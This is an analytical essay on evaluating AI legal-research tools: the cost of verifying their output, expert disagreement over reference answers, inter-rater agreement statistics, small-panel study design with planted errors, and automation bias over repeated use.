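An office can also estimate how often its system omits something. Lawyers already do this in electronic discovery, where software searches large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. People review a sample, calculate the software's precision and recall, and use these rates to decide whether the software is good enough. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Williams thinks it does not work for AI-written documents, because each one is unique and there is no fixed set of items to count omissions against.

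Proposed norms are a partial exception, because a code contains a finite number of provisions. An office could choose 50 past cases at random, have lawyers research them fully without seeing the system's proposals, and count the cases in which the system missed a provision that mattered. If it missed one in five cases out of the 50, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The sample would not show which cases outside it contained an omission. Exceptions created by court decisions would be harder to count, and the lawyers might disagree about which provisions mattered.

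### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, the legal scholar Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI's efficiency gains bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. He bases this on the tools' unreliability and on lawyers' duties of honesty, including the duty not to mislead the court.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no studies of how long lawyers spend on each step. It also argues that a fair comparison should count only the extra checking that AI creates, since lawyers already review memos by junior colleagues and reports by experts. The reply adds that even a mediocre first draft saves time because editing is faster than writing, but it offers no timings of its own.

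In a comment, a reader with more than thirty years in practice defended the paradox. He argued that conventional research leads to real cases, whereas a lawyer using AI can waste a long time looking for an invented one. He added that lawyers must also check for what the AI left out.

Both sides can be right about different tasks. The time a task takes with AI is roughly:

time with AI = reading the proposal + checking it + (share of proposals rejected × time to redo them)

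AI saves time when this total is less than the time the task takes without it. The following table compares finding a date in a case file with choosing the norm that governs a dispute. All the figures are invented. In this example, the reviewer rejects 10% of the dates and spends six minutes finding each correct one. The reviewer also rejects 20% of the main provisions and spends ten minutes finding each replacement.

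| Step | Finding a date | Choosing a norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | **6 minutes** | **40 minutes** |
| Read the proposal | 0.5 | 2 |
| Check the cited page or provision | 1 | 3 |
| Search for exceptions | 0 | 30 |
| Redo rejected proposals, on average | 0.6 | 2 |
| **With AI** | **2.1 minutes** | **37 minutes** |
| **Time saved** | **3.9 minutes** | **3 minutes** |

The tool cuts the time spent on the date by 65%, but the time spent on the norm by less than 8%, because the search for exceptions takes 30 minutes with or without it. The tool would stop saving time on the date only if the reviewer rejected more than 75% of its answers, and on the norm only if the reviewer rejected more than 50%.

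A lawyer who skips the search for exceptions finishes the second task in seven minutes and appears to save 33 minutes, but nearly all of that saving comes from skipping the search.

Whether the search is worth the lawyer's time depends on how often it finds an exception. Suppose a missed exception takes 20 hours to fix later. A 30-minute search breaks even if it has a 2.5% chance of finding one, since 2.5% of 20 hours is 30 minutes. If the chance is 10%, the search saves on average four times as much time as it takes, and if it is 1%, it takes more time than it saves. A lawyer who has no error rate for the tool cannot tell which case applies. The calculation also counts only the lawyer's time, although a client may lose money or a home because of the mistake.

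Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds full verification too expensive: turn down the task, do without the tool, use it only for parts that are easy to check, repeat the work in full, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. He warns that some options may still expose the lawyer to liability. Using the tool only for easily checked parts suits proposed norms well. The system could suggest search terms and candidate provisions, while the lawyer remains responsible for searching for exceptions.

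### What trials of AI-assisted legal work have found

Randomised trials suggest that AI can make some legal work better or faster, though few have tested it on choosing a norm. Of the 2026 trials described earlier, the Minnesota study found that AI mostly improved the work, and the Los Angeles court trial found that it made checking faster and more accurate. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* cites Schwarcz and Choi (2023), who found that language models helped law students draft documents faster.

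These results measure overall speed or quality, so they do not settle the dispute over the cost of verification. To settle it, a trial would need to require participants to check their work to the standard a court demands, and record how long the checking took. For proposed norms, it would also need to include cases in which the system had missed an exception. Otherwise, participants who did not search for exceptions would look the most efficient.

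## What counts as the right answer when legal experts disagree?

Testing whether an AI system proposes the right norm requires a reference answer for each case. Lawyers usually supply it, and they often disagree. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) paired passages from French judgments with articles of the Civil Code and asked whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, separately judged all 1,015 pairs and agreed on 66.6% of them. One other researcher decided the remaining 339, about a third of the reference answers.

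Errors in the reference answers affect the scores of both tools and reviewers. A tool loses marks for a correct proposal that the experts missed, and a reviewer who rejects a bad proposal may be marked wrong if the reference answers include it.

### Why a single answer is hard to fix

Several provisions may apply to the same facts. Su, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *STARD*, the Chinese collection mentioned earlier, give the example of someone who asks whether disclosing a patient's medical information invades the patient's privacy. The reference answer has three articles, which define sensitive personal information, set out the general right to privacy, and make medical staff liable for disclosing patients' information. A lawyer who proposed only the last could reasonably say that it answers the question, but would score a recall of one third. About 45% of the questions in the collection have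 more than one article in the reference answer.

Relevance also comes in degrees. Wiggers, Verberne and Zwenne (2018), in *Exploration of Intrinsic Relevance Judgments by Legal Professionals in Information Retrieval Systems*, showed 43 Dutch legal professionals eleven pairs of search results and asked which result in each pair should rank higher. The average split was 31 to 12, with one pair dividing them 40 to 3 and another 20 to 23. The reasons they gave most often were the title or summary, the type of document and how recent it was. They saw only titles and summaries, so they might have agreed more after reading the documents. Still, a yes-or-no label hides differences in relevance by giving a provision that decides the case the same mark as one that gives useful background.

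Some disputes come from the wording of the law. Suppose the invented Article 11 required landlords to send the itemised list within a reasonable time, and one sent it after 20 days. One lawyer may think the landlord can still make deductions and another may think he can't, although neither has misread anything. Floro and colleagues cite H. L. A. Hart's account of this problem, in which a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is uncertain.

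Experts can also disagree about whether one set of rules displaces another. In one of the French passages, a court called a copy of a credit agreement only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One expert thought the court was applying that article. A second disagreed, because the Consumer Code has its own rules of proof for consumer credit, and the third expert agreed with the second.

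### Slips, unclear instructions and open questions

How to deal with a disagreement depends on its cause:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One lawyer overlooks that the letting lasted ten weeks | Return the case to the lawyer for correction |
| Unclear instructions | One lawyer lists only provisions that decide the case, and the other adds useful background | Define "relevant" in the rubric, the written scoring guide, and label the cases again |
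| Open question of law | The lawyers disagree about whether 20 days is a reasonable time | Record both answers, with reasons |

The labels alone do not show why lawyers disagree, so each lawyer should also write a short reason. If one lawyer withdraws a label after reading the other's reason, the disagreement came from a slip. If their labels differ but their reasons show that they agree about the law, the instructions were probably unclear. Any remaining disagreement is probably over an open legal question.

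Slips may be more common than lawyers expect. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, studied an exercise in which reviewers decided whether documents were relevant to requests in mock lawsuits. Participating teams could appeal decisions to a senior lawyer. The senior lawyer reversed 28.8% of the decisions that a document was relevant and 2.6% of the decisions that it was not. The researchers examined a random sample of the reversed decisions and thought the right answer was clear in more than 90% of them.

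They illustrate the point with a game in which eleven specialists looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those taller than they were wide, without a ruler. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case. Disagreement therefore does not prove that a question is a matter of opinion. But Grossman and Cormack helped to run the document exercise and made the judgments about arguability themselves. Deciding whether an email discusses shredding documents is also easier than deciding whether a norm governs a dispute, so open questions are probably more common among proposed norms.

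Unclear instructions were the main problem in *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2023), a study of human rights cases. Two specialists read the facts of 40 cases and highlighted the passages that bore on each article the applicant had invoked. Their agreement was weak, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which were probably secondary, and 0.28 for the rest. The specialists said they had needed to know which allegations were the main ones. Agreement was no lower in cases where the judges had split, although a split vote should be a sign of an open question. The researchers suggest that later decisions may have settled those questions before the specialists read the cases.

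Raters can correct slips without copying each other. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck et al., 2024), law students marked features such as exceptions in 200 provisions. They then learned where they disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could revise their work. For the text of exceptions, agreement among three students rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement. Revision didn't always help, since alpha for if-then statements fell from 0.78 to 0.74.

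Researchers usually try the rubric on a few cases first to find unclear instructions. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students classified the reasoning in paragraphs from court opinions, discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on most, and revised the instructions. Van Dijck and colleagues held more than ten training rounds before the real labelling began.

Practice differs most on open questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which, when reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group considers the question and decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. This gives every case a single answer, which simplifies scoring but can make a tool look wrong for taking a respectable minority view.

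When experts disagree about a case, recording both answers keeps a tool's score from depending on which one they chose as the reference. Suppose a test has 45 settled cases and five open ones. A tool gets 40 of the settled cases right and gives a defensible answer in all five open cases. With a single reference answer for each case, it could score anywhere from 80% to 90%. Reporting 40 out of 45 and, separately, five defensible answers out of five is more informative. Each recorded answer should cite legal authority, or a lawyer's mistake could be recorded as a second defensible answer.

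### Building the reference answers

Lawyers should research each case independently before they see any tool's output. Su and colleagues followed this approach and told their annotators, who came from prominent law schools, not to use generative models. The annotators identified the field of law, translated the everyday facts into legal terms, and chose the articles that matched. Two annotators worked on each question, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. The researchers dropped questions on which the two disagreed, so the remaining questions may be easier than those lawyers meet in practice. The paper gives 1,543 as both the number of questions used to measure agreement and the number kept, so the number dropped is unclear.

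Manual search also has gaps. The last step of Su and colleagues' method keeps an article in the reference answer only if it was found in the first step, when the annotator chose the field. In their worked example, this removes an article that two of the three facts pointed to. An exception in another code could be lost in the same way.

Pooling reduces such gaps by combining candidates from several sources. In the deposit example, one system might return Articles 10 and 11, another might return only Article 10, and a lawyer searching by hand might find Articles 10 and 12. The pool contains all three articles, and the experts judge each one. They should not know which source proposed an article, because a machine's label can change how lawyers rate a text. Articles outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, which puts a new system at a disadvantage if it finds an article that no earlier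 source found.

A pool built from a single system is much riskier. If experts see only Articles 10 and 11 and mark each as relevant or irrelevant, they may agree perfectly and still leave Article 12 out of the reference answer. That system then gets a recall of 100%. A better system that also finds Article 12 gets a precision of two thirds, because the test counts its most important result as a mistake. Grossman and Cormack (2021) describe a related effect in document review, where people who screen a machine's results raise precision at the expense of recall. Screening alone can remove items from the list but not add any.

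Researchers can look for omissions by sampling the pairs a model rejected. Floro and colleagues used one model to find the five closest articles for each passage and another, OpenAI's o3, to filter the resulting pairs. They then checked 100 of the pairs o3 had rejected and found none in which the passage applied the article. They conclude that fewer than about 3% of o3's rejections were wrong. That rate is low, but o3 rejected more than 36,000 pairs, so 3% would still be about 1,100 missed applications. The check also could not find articles that the first model had left out of its five.

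When three or more experts have judged the candidates, researchers can take the majority view as the answer. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains that they may discard ties or have another person decide them. Voting is simple, but two experts who overlook the same exception will outvote one who notices it.

In adjudication, a further expert decides the disputed cases. The adjudicator can weigh reasons as well as votes, but has great influence over the result. In the French study, one of the first two experts said "yes" to 508 pairs and the other to 681. The adjudicator answered "no" in 314 of the 339 disputes, so the final reference answers contain only 450 "yes" answers, fewer than either expert had given. A tool that answered as the more generous expert did would be marked wrong on many pairs.

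The best combination of models in that study produced 66 wrong "yes" answers, 45 of them on disputed pairs. This is partly because disputed pairs made up more than half of the pairs whose correct answer was "no". But the error rate was also higher on disputed pairs, at 14.3% compared with 8.4% on pairs where the first two experts had agreed. Some of these errors may be defensible readings that the adjudicator rejected.

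Arbiters also need the freedom to give an answer that no rater proposed. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), the arbiter checked each disagreement against the instructions and legal theory, but had to choose one of the original raters' labels. When reviewing a proposed norm, this restriction would prevent the arbiter from adding an exception that both raters had missed. Someone should also check a sample of the cases on which the raters agreed, since these never reach the arbiter.

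### What agreement statistics show and hide

Agreement statistics show how far raters agreed, but many legal datasets come with little such information. Braun's *I beg to differ* reviews how researchers handle disagreement in legal data. Van Dijck and colleagues report that the review covered 29 publications, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, and that researchers often described the labelling only by stating that a legal expert had done it.

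The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two lawyers each accept or reject 100 proposed norms:

| | Second lawyer accepts | Second lawyer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer accepts | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| First lawyer rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 94 + 1 = 95 items, so raw agreement is 0.95. But two lawyers who accepted nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to correct for this with the same formula:

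agreement beyond chance = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa is calculated as if each lawyer accepted items at random, at their own usual rate. Both would then accept 0.97 × 0.96 of the items and both would reject 0.03 × 0.04, so the lawyers would agree on 0.9324 of the items by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26.

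AC1 calculates chance agreement from the average acceptance rate, here 0.965. For two categories, chance agreement is 2 × 0.965 × (1 − 0.965), or about 0.068. AC1 is then (0.95 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95. Chance agreement in this formula never exceeds 0.5, and it approaches zero when nearly all the items fall into one category, which keeps AC1 close to raw agreement.

The next table keeps raw agreement at 0.95, with the five disputed items always split 3 to 2, and changes only the other 95.

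| Both accept | Both reject | Split | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| 48 | 47 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Moving a single item from "both reject" to "both accept" takes kappa from 0.26 to slightly below zero. Kappa therefore doesn't show how often the lawyers agreed, and careful raters can score poorly on it when there are few bad proposals to find. Raw agreement and AC1 barely change, but they don't show whether the lawyers agree on which proposals to reject, which matters more for a test of legal review. Of the original 100 proposals, six were rejected by at least one lawyer and only one by both. That is almost no evidence that the lawyers agree on what is wrong, although they do agree on what is acceptable.

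The same gap appears in real data. In the study by van Dijck and colleagues, students agreed on the text of exceptions 92% of the time before revising their work, but alpha was only 0.61. No single number replaces the table of counts, which is short and lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

### *LP-Eval*: two experts and 100 legal propositions

*LP-Eval*, the study of machine-written statements of EU case law, shows how much can depend on these choices. Xu and colleagues took 50 paragraphs from ten judgments, five well established and five recent, and had two language models, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3, each write one proposition per paragraph. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law rated the 100 propositions.

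The researchers interviewed two law professors to design the rubric, tried it on a sample and refined it. It has three steps:

1. The rater checks that the proposition has three required parts, called the stance, the object and the specification. The object must be a normative statement, not a factual one. A proposition without all three is invalid.
2. The rater scores five qualities from 1 to 3.
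3. The rater gives an overall score from 1 to 3.

The average scores were high. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between established and recent cases.

| Quality | All | Established cases | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the facts of the case | 2.96 | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| Fidelity to the source | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Generality | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conciseness | 2.48 | 2.58 | 2.38* |
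| Independence from the source | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.11* |
| **Overall** | **2.50** | **2.66** | **2.35*** |

The largest difference was in independence from the source, a criterion on which a proposition loses marks if it refers explicitly to the legal source. That suits a textbook, which states the law in general terms. But a lawyer checking a proposed norm needs the article number, so a sentence that includes it could be more useful to the lawyer despite being worse for a textbook. Each group also comes from only five judgments, which may differ in ways unrelated to their age.

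The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports that 95 of 100 propositions were valid, but elsewhere that 5 of 200 were invalid. The second figure may count individual ratings, since two experts each rated the 100 propositions. If so, both figures can be right only if exactly one expert rejected each of the five invalid propositions. The experts would then have agreed on 95% of the propositions but never that one was invalid, so kappa would be zero or slightly below. The paper doesn't include the table of counts needed to check this. It reports that all five lacked a proper object and that the experts often disagreed about this part, perhaps because legal norms have several subtypes. This suggests that the instructions were unclear, which a better definition could fix.

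Xu and colleagues chose AC1 over kappa because most ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make kappa misleadingly low. They report the experts' AC1 as 0.96 in one place and 0.94 in another, without explaining the difference. Either value is evidence that the experts used the scale similarly, but not that they could reliably identify a bad proposition.

The researchers also tested three models as LLM judges. Two gave every proposition the highest score. The third, GPT-OSS, followed the rubric, and its agreement with the two experts, measured by AC1, was 0.91 and 0.93. Agreement fell to 0.85 when it gave only an overall score without the rubric. Yet its scores did not differ significantly between established and recent cases, although the experts rated the established ones clearly higher. An LLM judge can therefore have high overall agreement with experts and still miss a pattern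 in their ratings. GPT-OSS had also written half of the propositions it was judging.

### *AIReg-Bench*: three experts and a scale from 1 to 5

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked for finer judgments and found much more disagreement. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the EU's AI Act, so the experts did not have to choose which provision to apply. Three of the six experts (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) scored each excerpt from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a very low probability that the system complied with the article and 5 a very high one.

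Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters, was 0.651. It works with more than two raters and, on a scale like this one, can count a 1 and a 5 as a greater disagreement than a 4 and a 5. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions. Marino and colleagues call their result moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two experts with opposite leanings. One tended to score 0.917 points low and the other 0.600 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both experts' scores because they did not want to exclude anyone after seeing the results. This was sensible, since removing raters who disagree makes the others look more consistent, and the strict expert may have noticed real defects. It is better to address such leanings before the main labelling by having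 the experts score the same few excerpts and discuss what separates a 2 from a 4.

The experts could also flag excerpts they found difficult, but rarely did. Getting a second independent opinion is therefore a better way to find disputed cases than asking experts how sure they are. Some of the disputes were probably open questions, because courts had not yet interpreted the Act.

The reference answer for each excerpt was the middle of the three experts' scores (the median). This limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient expert, but it can also discard a serious objection. For one credit-scoring system, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 on the article about risk management. The median is 5, so a model that gave the system a 1 would be as wrong as the scale allows, even though one expert gave the same score. Each expert also wrote an explanation of up to 750 characters. A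 fourth lawyer could read the three explanations and decide whether the 1 was a mistake or the other two experts had missed something.

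## What can a test with two to five experts show?

A test with two to five lawyers can show that a careful reviewer can miss a certain kind of error, and roughly how long checking takes. It cannot show how often lawyers in general catch such errors, because a small group may be unusually sharp or careless. Panels of this size are still common because lawyers' time is expensive and a narrow field may have few specialists. For example, *LP-Eval* had two raters, and *AIReg-Bench* had three for each excerpt.

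### Experts who grade and experts who take the test

Experts in a study can be graders or participants. Graders judge the tool's output, and their opinions are the measurement. Participants review proposals as they would at work, and someone else scores their reviews against answers fixed beforehand.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) used experts as graders, whereas the law students in the Los Angeles court trial were participants. Law enforcement investigators scored AI-written defence arguments in 50 criminal cases from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. The paper's own system averaged 4.42. This is evidence that the investigators thought well of its arguments, but the study did not test whether they would notice a bad one.

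The two roles are easy to confuse when an office tries out a tool and asks its lawyers to accept or reject each proposal. Williams reports that a New York State Bar Association playbook tells organisations to track the share of outputs accepted on first review. Suppose a panel approves 90 of 100 proposals. Any of the following could be true:

| Wrong proposals among the 100 | What the panel rejected | Catch rate |
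|---|---|---|
| 10 | All ten wrong proposals | 100% |
| 10 | Ten sound proposals | 0% |
| 30 | Ten of the wrong proposals | 33% |

The panel has measured its approval, which is 90% in every row. Calculating its catch rate requires answers from someone outside the panel.

### What 24 catches out of 30 can mean

Suppose three experts each review 40 proposals, ten of which contain a planted error. Together they catch 24 of the 30 errors, or 80%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well. The textbook formula, 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 66% to 94%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research showing that intervals of this type are unreliable with a few hundred items or fewer. The Wilson score interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 63% to 90%.

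Both formulas treat the 30 judgments as independent, but only three people made them. If the experts caught 10, 9 and 5 errors, the result depends heavily on who took part. Without the third expert, the catch rate is 95%, and without the first it is 70%. If all three were equally good, scores at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

Calculating a confidence interval for lawyers in general means treating the experts as a sample of three. The usual formula for such a small sample, the mean plus or minus 4.3 standard errors, gives a range from 14% to 100%. If each expert had caught eight, the range would have zero width. That would be just as misleading, because three scores are too few to show how much lawyers vary.

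The design effect is a way to estimate how much information is lost when the same people make many judgments:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per expert. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two judgments by the same expert are than two by different experts. With 40 judgments per expert and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so 120 judgments provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. The catch rate depends only on the ten planted errors per expert, so its design effect is 1.9. Those 30 judgments are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, which widens the Wilson interval to about 55% to 93%.

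The correlation for lawyers reviewing proposed norms is unknown. Scores of 10, 9 and 5 would suggest a value of about 0.3, but an estimate from three people is very rough. *How Many Sources* cites simulations in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate this correlation well enough to plan a larger trial. It also warns that standard corrections for grouped data make results look too precise when there are few groups. Researchers running a small study can at least repeat their calculations with several values of the correlation, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

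Judgments can also be related because they concern the same case. If all three experts see the same ten planted errors, one very obvious error adds three catches. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical answers, had 48 items for each question, and even an assumed correlation of 0.05 among them gave a design effect of 3.35.

A perfect score can also overstate a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a reviewer with no misses in 30 trials could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. If the 30 judgments count as only 16 independent ones, the limit rises to about 19%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a miss.

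### More experts or more cases?

The design effect also helps to decide whether to recruit more experts or write more cases. The following figures assume a correlation of 0.1.

| Experts | Planted errors each | Total judgments | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 24 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 32 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 63 |

Doubling the number of experts improves an estimate about lawyers in general more than quadrupling the number of errors each expert sees. However many cases the experts review, they can't provide more than the equivalent of n/ρ independent judgments, where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation. At this correlation, the limit for three experts is 30.

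More cases give a more precise result for each expert. If a lawyer catches 8 of 10 errors, the interval for their detection rate is 49% to 94%, and if they catch 32 of 40, it narrows to 65% to 90%. More cases can also cover more fields of law and more kinds of error if they are varied, but forty problems about one tenancy statute would mostly test knowledge of that statute.

*LegalWorld* (2026) used 217 evaluators, who were law students or had taken legal courses. They reviewed only five or six cases each and produced 18,992 ratings in total. With so many evaluators, one eccentric evaluator has little effect on the results. But all the ratings concern the same 100 cases, and each questionnaire contributed 16 ratings, so they provide far less evidence than 18,992 independent ratings would.

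Graders' scores also become more reliable when more people's scores are averaged. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had experts rate simulated counselling sessions. It measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that the scores reflect only differences between sessions. On most measures, the reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and about 0.8 for the average of 15. Starting from 0.2, the standard formula for averaging gives about 0.33 for two experts and 0.56 for five. Lawyers answering narrow questions with a clear rubric should be more reliable than people giving overall impressions of a conversation, but a panel of five may still be noisy.

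A larger panel also makes an unusual rater easier to recognise. In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), one of ten raters gave both systems the lowest scores and pulled down the panel's agreement. Comparison with the other nine showed that this rater was using the scale differently. With only two raters, nobody could tell which one was unusual.

### A study that four lawyers could complete

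The following design uses 48 closed cases and takes each lawyer about 12 hours, at 15 minutes per case. Nobody has tested it.

1. **Fix the reference answers.** Two lawyers who will not take part research each case without seeing the tool's output, and a third settles their disagreements. Cases that turn on an open question of law go into a separate group. *Schematize* (2026), a study of software for legal research, followed a similar order: its experts wrote down what information they needed before the system had produced anything.
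2. **Plant the errors.** The organisers take correct proposals for 16 cases and put one error in each. Six proposals omit a decisive exception. Two each have an invented norm, a real norm that does not support the claim, a missing element, an outdated version and a norm from the wrong jurisdiction. The organisers also reword the sound proposals slightly, so that editing does not give the errors away.
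3. **Divide the cases.** Sets A and B each have 24 cases and eight planted errors, including three missed exceptions. Each lawyer reviews one set with proposals and the other without.
4. **Conceal what would influence the result.** The lawyers know that some proposals are wrong, but not how many or in what way. The person who scores the answers does not know who wrote them or, as far as possible, whether that lawyer had seen a proposal.
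5. **Record time and searches.** The software logs the minutes spent on each case and the provisions the lawyer opened.
6. **Score the reasons.** A rejection counts as a catch only if the lawyer identifies the actual error. Choosing the right replacement earns a separate score, and so does accepting a sound proposal.
7. **Write the plan before the first session.** It names the main result, the scoring rules and the grounds for excluding data. It also provides for an outside lawyer to decide what happens if a participant shows that a reference answer is wrong.

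The order of work is balanced as follows:

| Lawyer | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with proposals | Set B without |
| 2 | Set B without proposals | Set A with |
| 3 | Set B with proposals | Set A without |
| 4 | Set A without proposals | Set B with |

Two lawyers answer each case with the tool and two without it, and nobody sees the same case twice. Two of the lawyers start with the tool and two start without it, so tiredness and practice affect both conditions about equally. *JudgmentLens* (2026) used a similar balanced comparison with 16 people without legal training, who read court judgments with and without a tool. A panel of two could use the first and fourth rows.

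The Los Angeles trial was limited by having few serious defects to catch. Planting errors solves this problem and is especially useful for omissions. Afane and colleagues did not systematically recheck provisions that were missing from both their tool's results and the government's list, so they could have missed an omission common to both. Organisers who delete an exception themselves know that it exists. They could choose exceptions that lawyers have overlooked in practice, much as Liu and colleagues modelled their planted citation errors on real filings.

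Each omission needs a matching case in which the proposal is correct. For example, the system might propose Article 10 for two tenants, one renting a flat for ten weeks and the other for ten months. The proposal is wrong for the first tenant because of Article 12, but right for the second. A lawyer who has learned to distrust Article 10 will wrongly reject the second proposal as well as the first, and so gain nothing overall.

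The logs help explain the misses. A lawyer who approves Article 10 in 40 seconds without opening Article 12 needs a different remedy from one who reads Article 12 and misunderstands it. The answers lawyers give without AI proposals show how often they overlook the same exception anyway, which helps separate over-reliance from ordinary error.

The four lawyers would make 32 judgments about planted errors, 12 of them about missed exceptions. Suppose they catch 5 of those 12 and 18 of the other 20. The Wilson intervals, without adjusting for clustering, are 19% to 68% for exceptions and 70% to 97% for the rest. If all four lawyers showed the same pattern, this would be fairly good evidence that these lawyers found missing exceptions harder to catch in these cases. But they would make only four judgments about each of the other five kinds of error, which is enough to show that such an error can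 get through but not to estimate how often.

The report should therefore give each lawyer's results as well as the totals. Williams also wants results to include details such as the task, the jurisdiction and the version of the tool.

### How reliance changes with use

One in three proposals is wrong in this design, which is probably a higher error rate than in most offices that would adopt such a tool. Frequent errors may keep the lawyers alert, so they could catch a larger share of the errors than they would after months with a tool that is usually right.

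Few experiments deal with such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 accounted for changing behaviour. They distinguish four effects. In the invented example below, lawyers choose the right norm in 70% of cases if they have never used the tool, 80% when they first use it, 74% after long use and 66% if they then lose it.

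| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after long use, against no use | −4 points |

A study that lasts a day or two mainly measures the immediate effect. In the example, such a study would make the tool look more than twice as useful as it is after long use.

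Mixing cases with and without the tool can also distort the result. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, each use makes a person more likely to follow the next recommendation. Someone who sees recommendations in only half of the cases develops the habit only half as far as someone who sees them every time. In a long trial, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

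−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with a recommendation, μ is how often the recommendations are right, and β is how far the habit can raise agreement with them. With p at 0.5, μ at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the trial underestimates the tool's effect on accuracy by eight percentage points.

The same model shows why accuracy is a poor measure of vigilance. If habit makes a person agree with the tool 20 percentage points more often, their overall accuracy rises by 16 points because the tool is usually right, but their catch rate for wrong recommendations falls by 20 points. A trial that reported only accuracy would make this growing bias look like an improvement.

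Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design in which some people always use the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. It needs at least twice as many people as time periods. Four lawyers could cover two periods, but with only one lawyer per pattern, the study could not separate the effect of the pattern from differences between the lawyers. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed about 175 people or more to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation, even when the bias was strong. For studies with few people, they suggest considering a simple split between those who always have the tool and those who never do. Their conclusions come from mathematics and simulation, and assume an algorithm that recommends a single decision and does not change.

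In the four-lawyer study, each lawyer uses the tool in one continuous block rather than alternating from case to case. The organisers can plant four errors in each half of the block and compare how many the lawyers catch. Catching 14 of 16 in the first half and 10 of 16 in the second would be a reason to investigate, though chance could easily produce that difference. For a better answer, an office could keep planting occasional errors in closed files for several months.

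### What a study with one expert can support

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, tested HAIMEDA, a system that helps write reports on damaged medical devices. Their only participant was a publicly appointed and sworn expert witness in Germany who writes such reports for insurers, courts and public authorities. After a training session, the researchers timed him on three reports with the system and three without it.

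He spent 50% less time on writing and 33% less on research, but twice as long on the final review. His total time fell by 30%. The final review must therefore have taken at most about 13% of his time without the system, so doubling it added little. Choosing a legal norm may involve much more checking. If review took 30% of the time and writing the other 70%, halving the writing time and doubling the review time would save only 5%.

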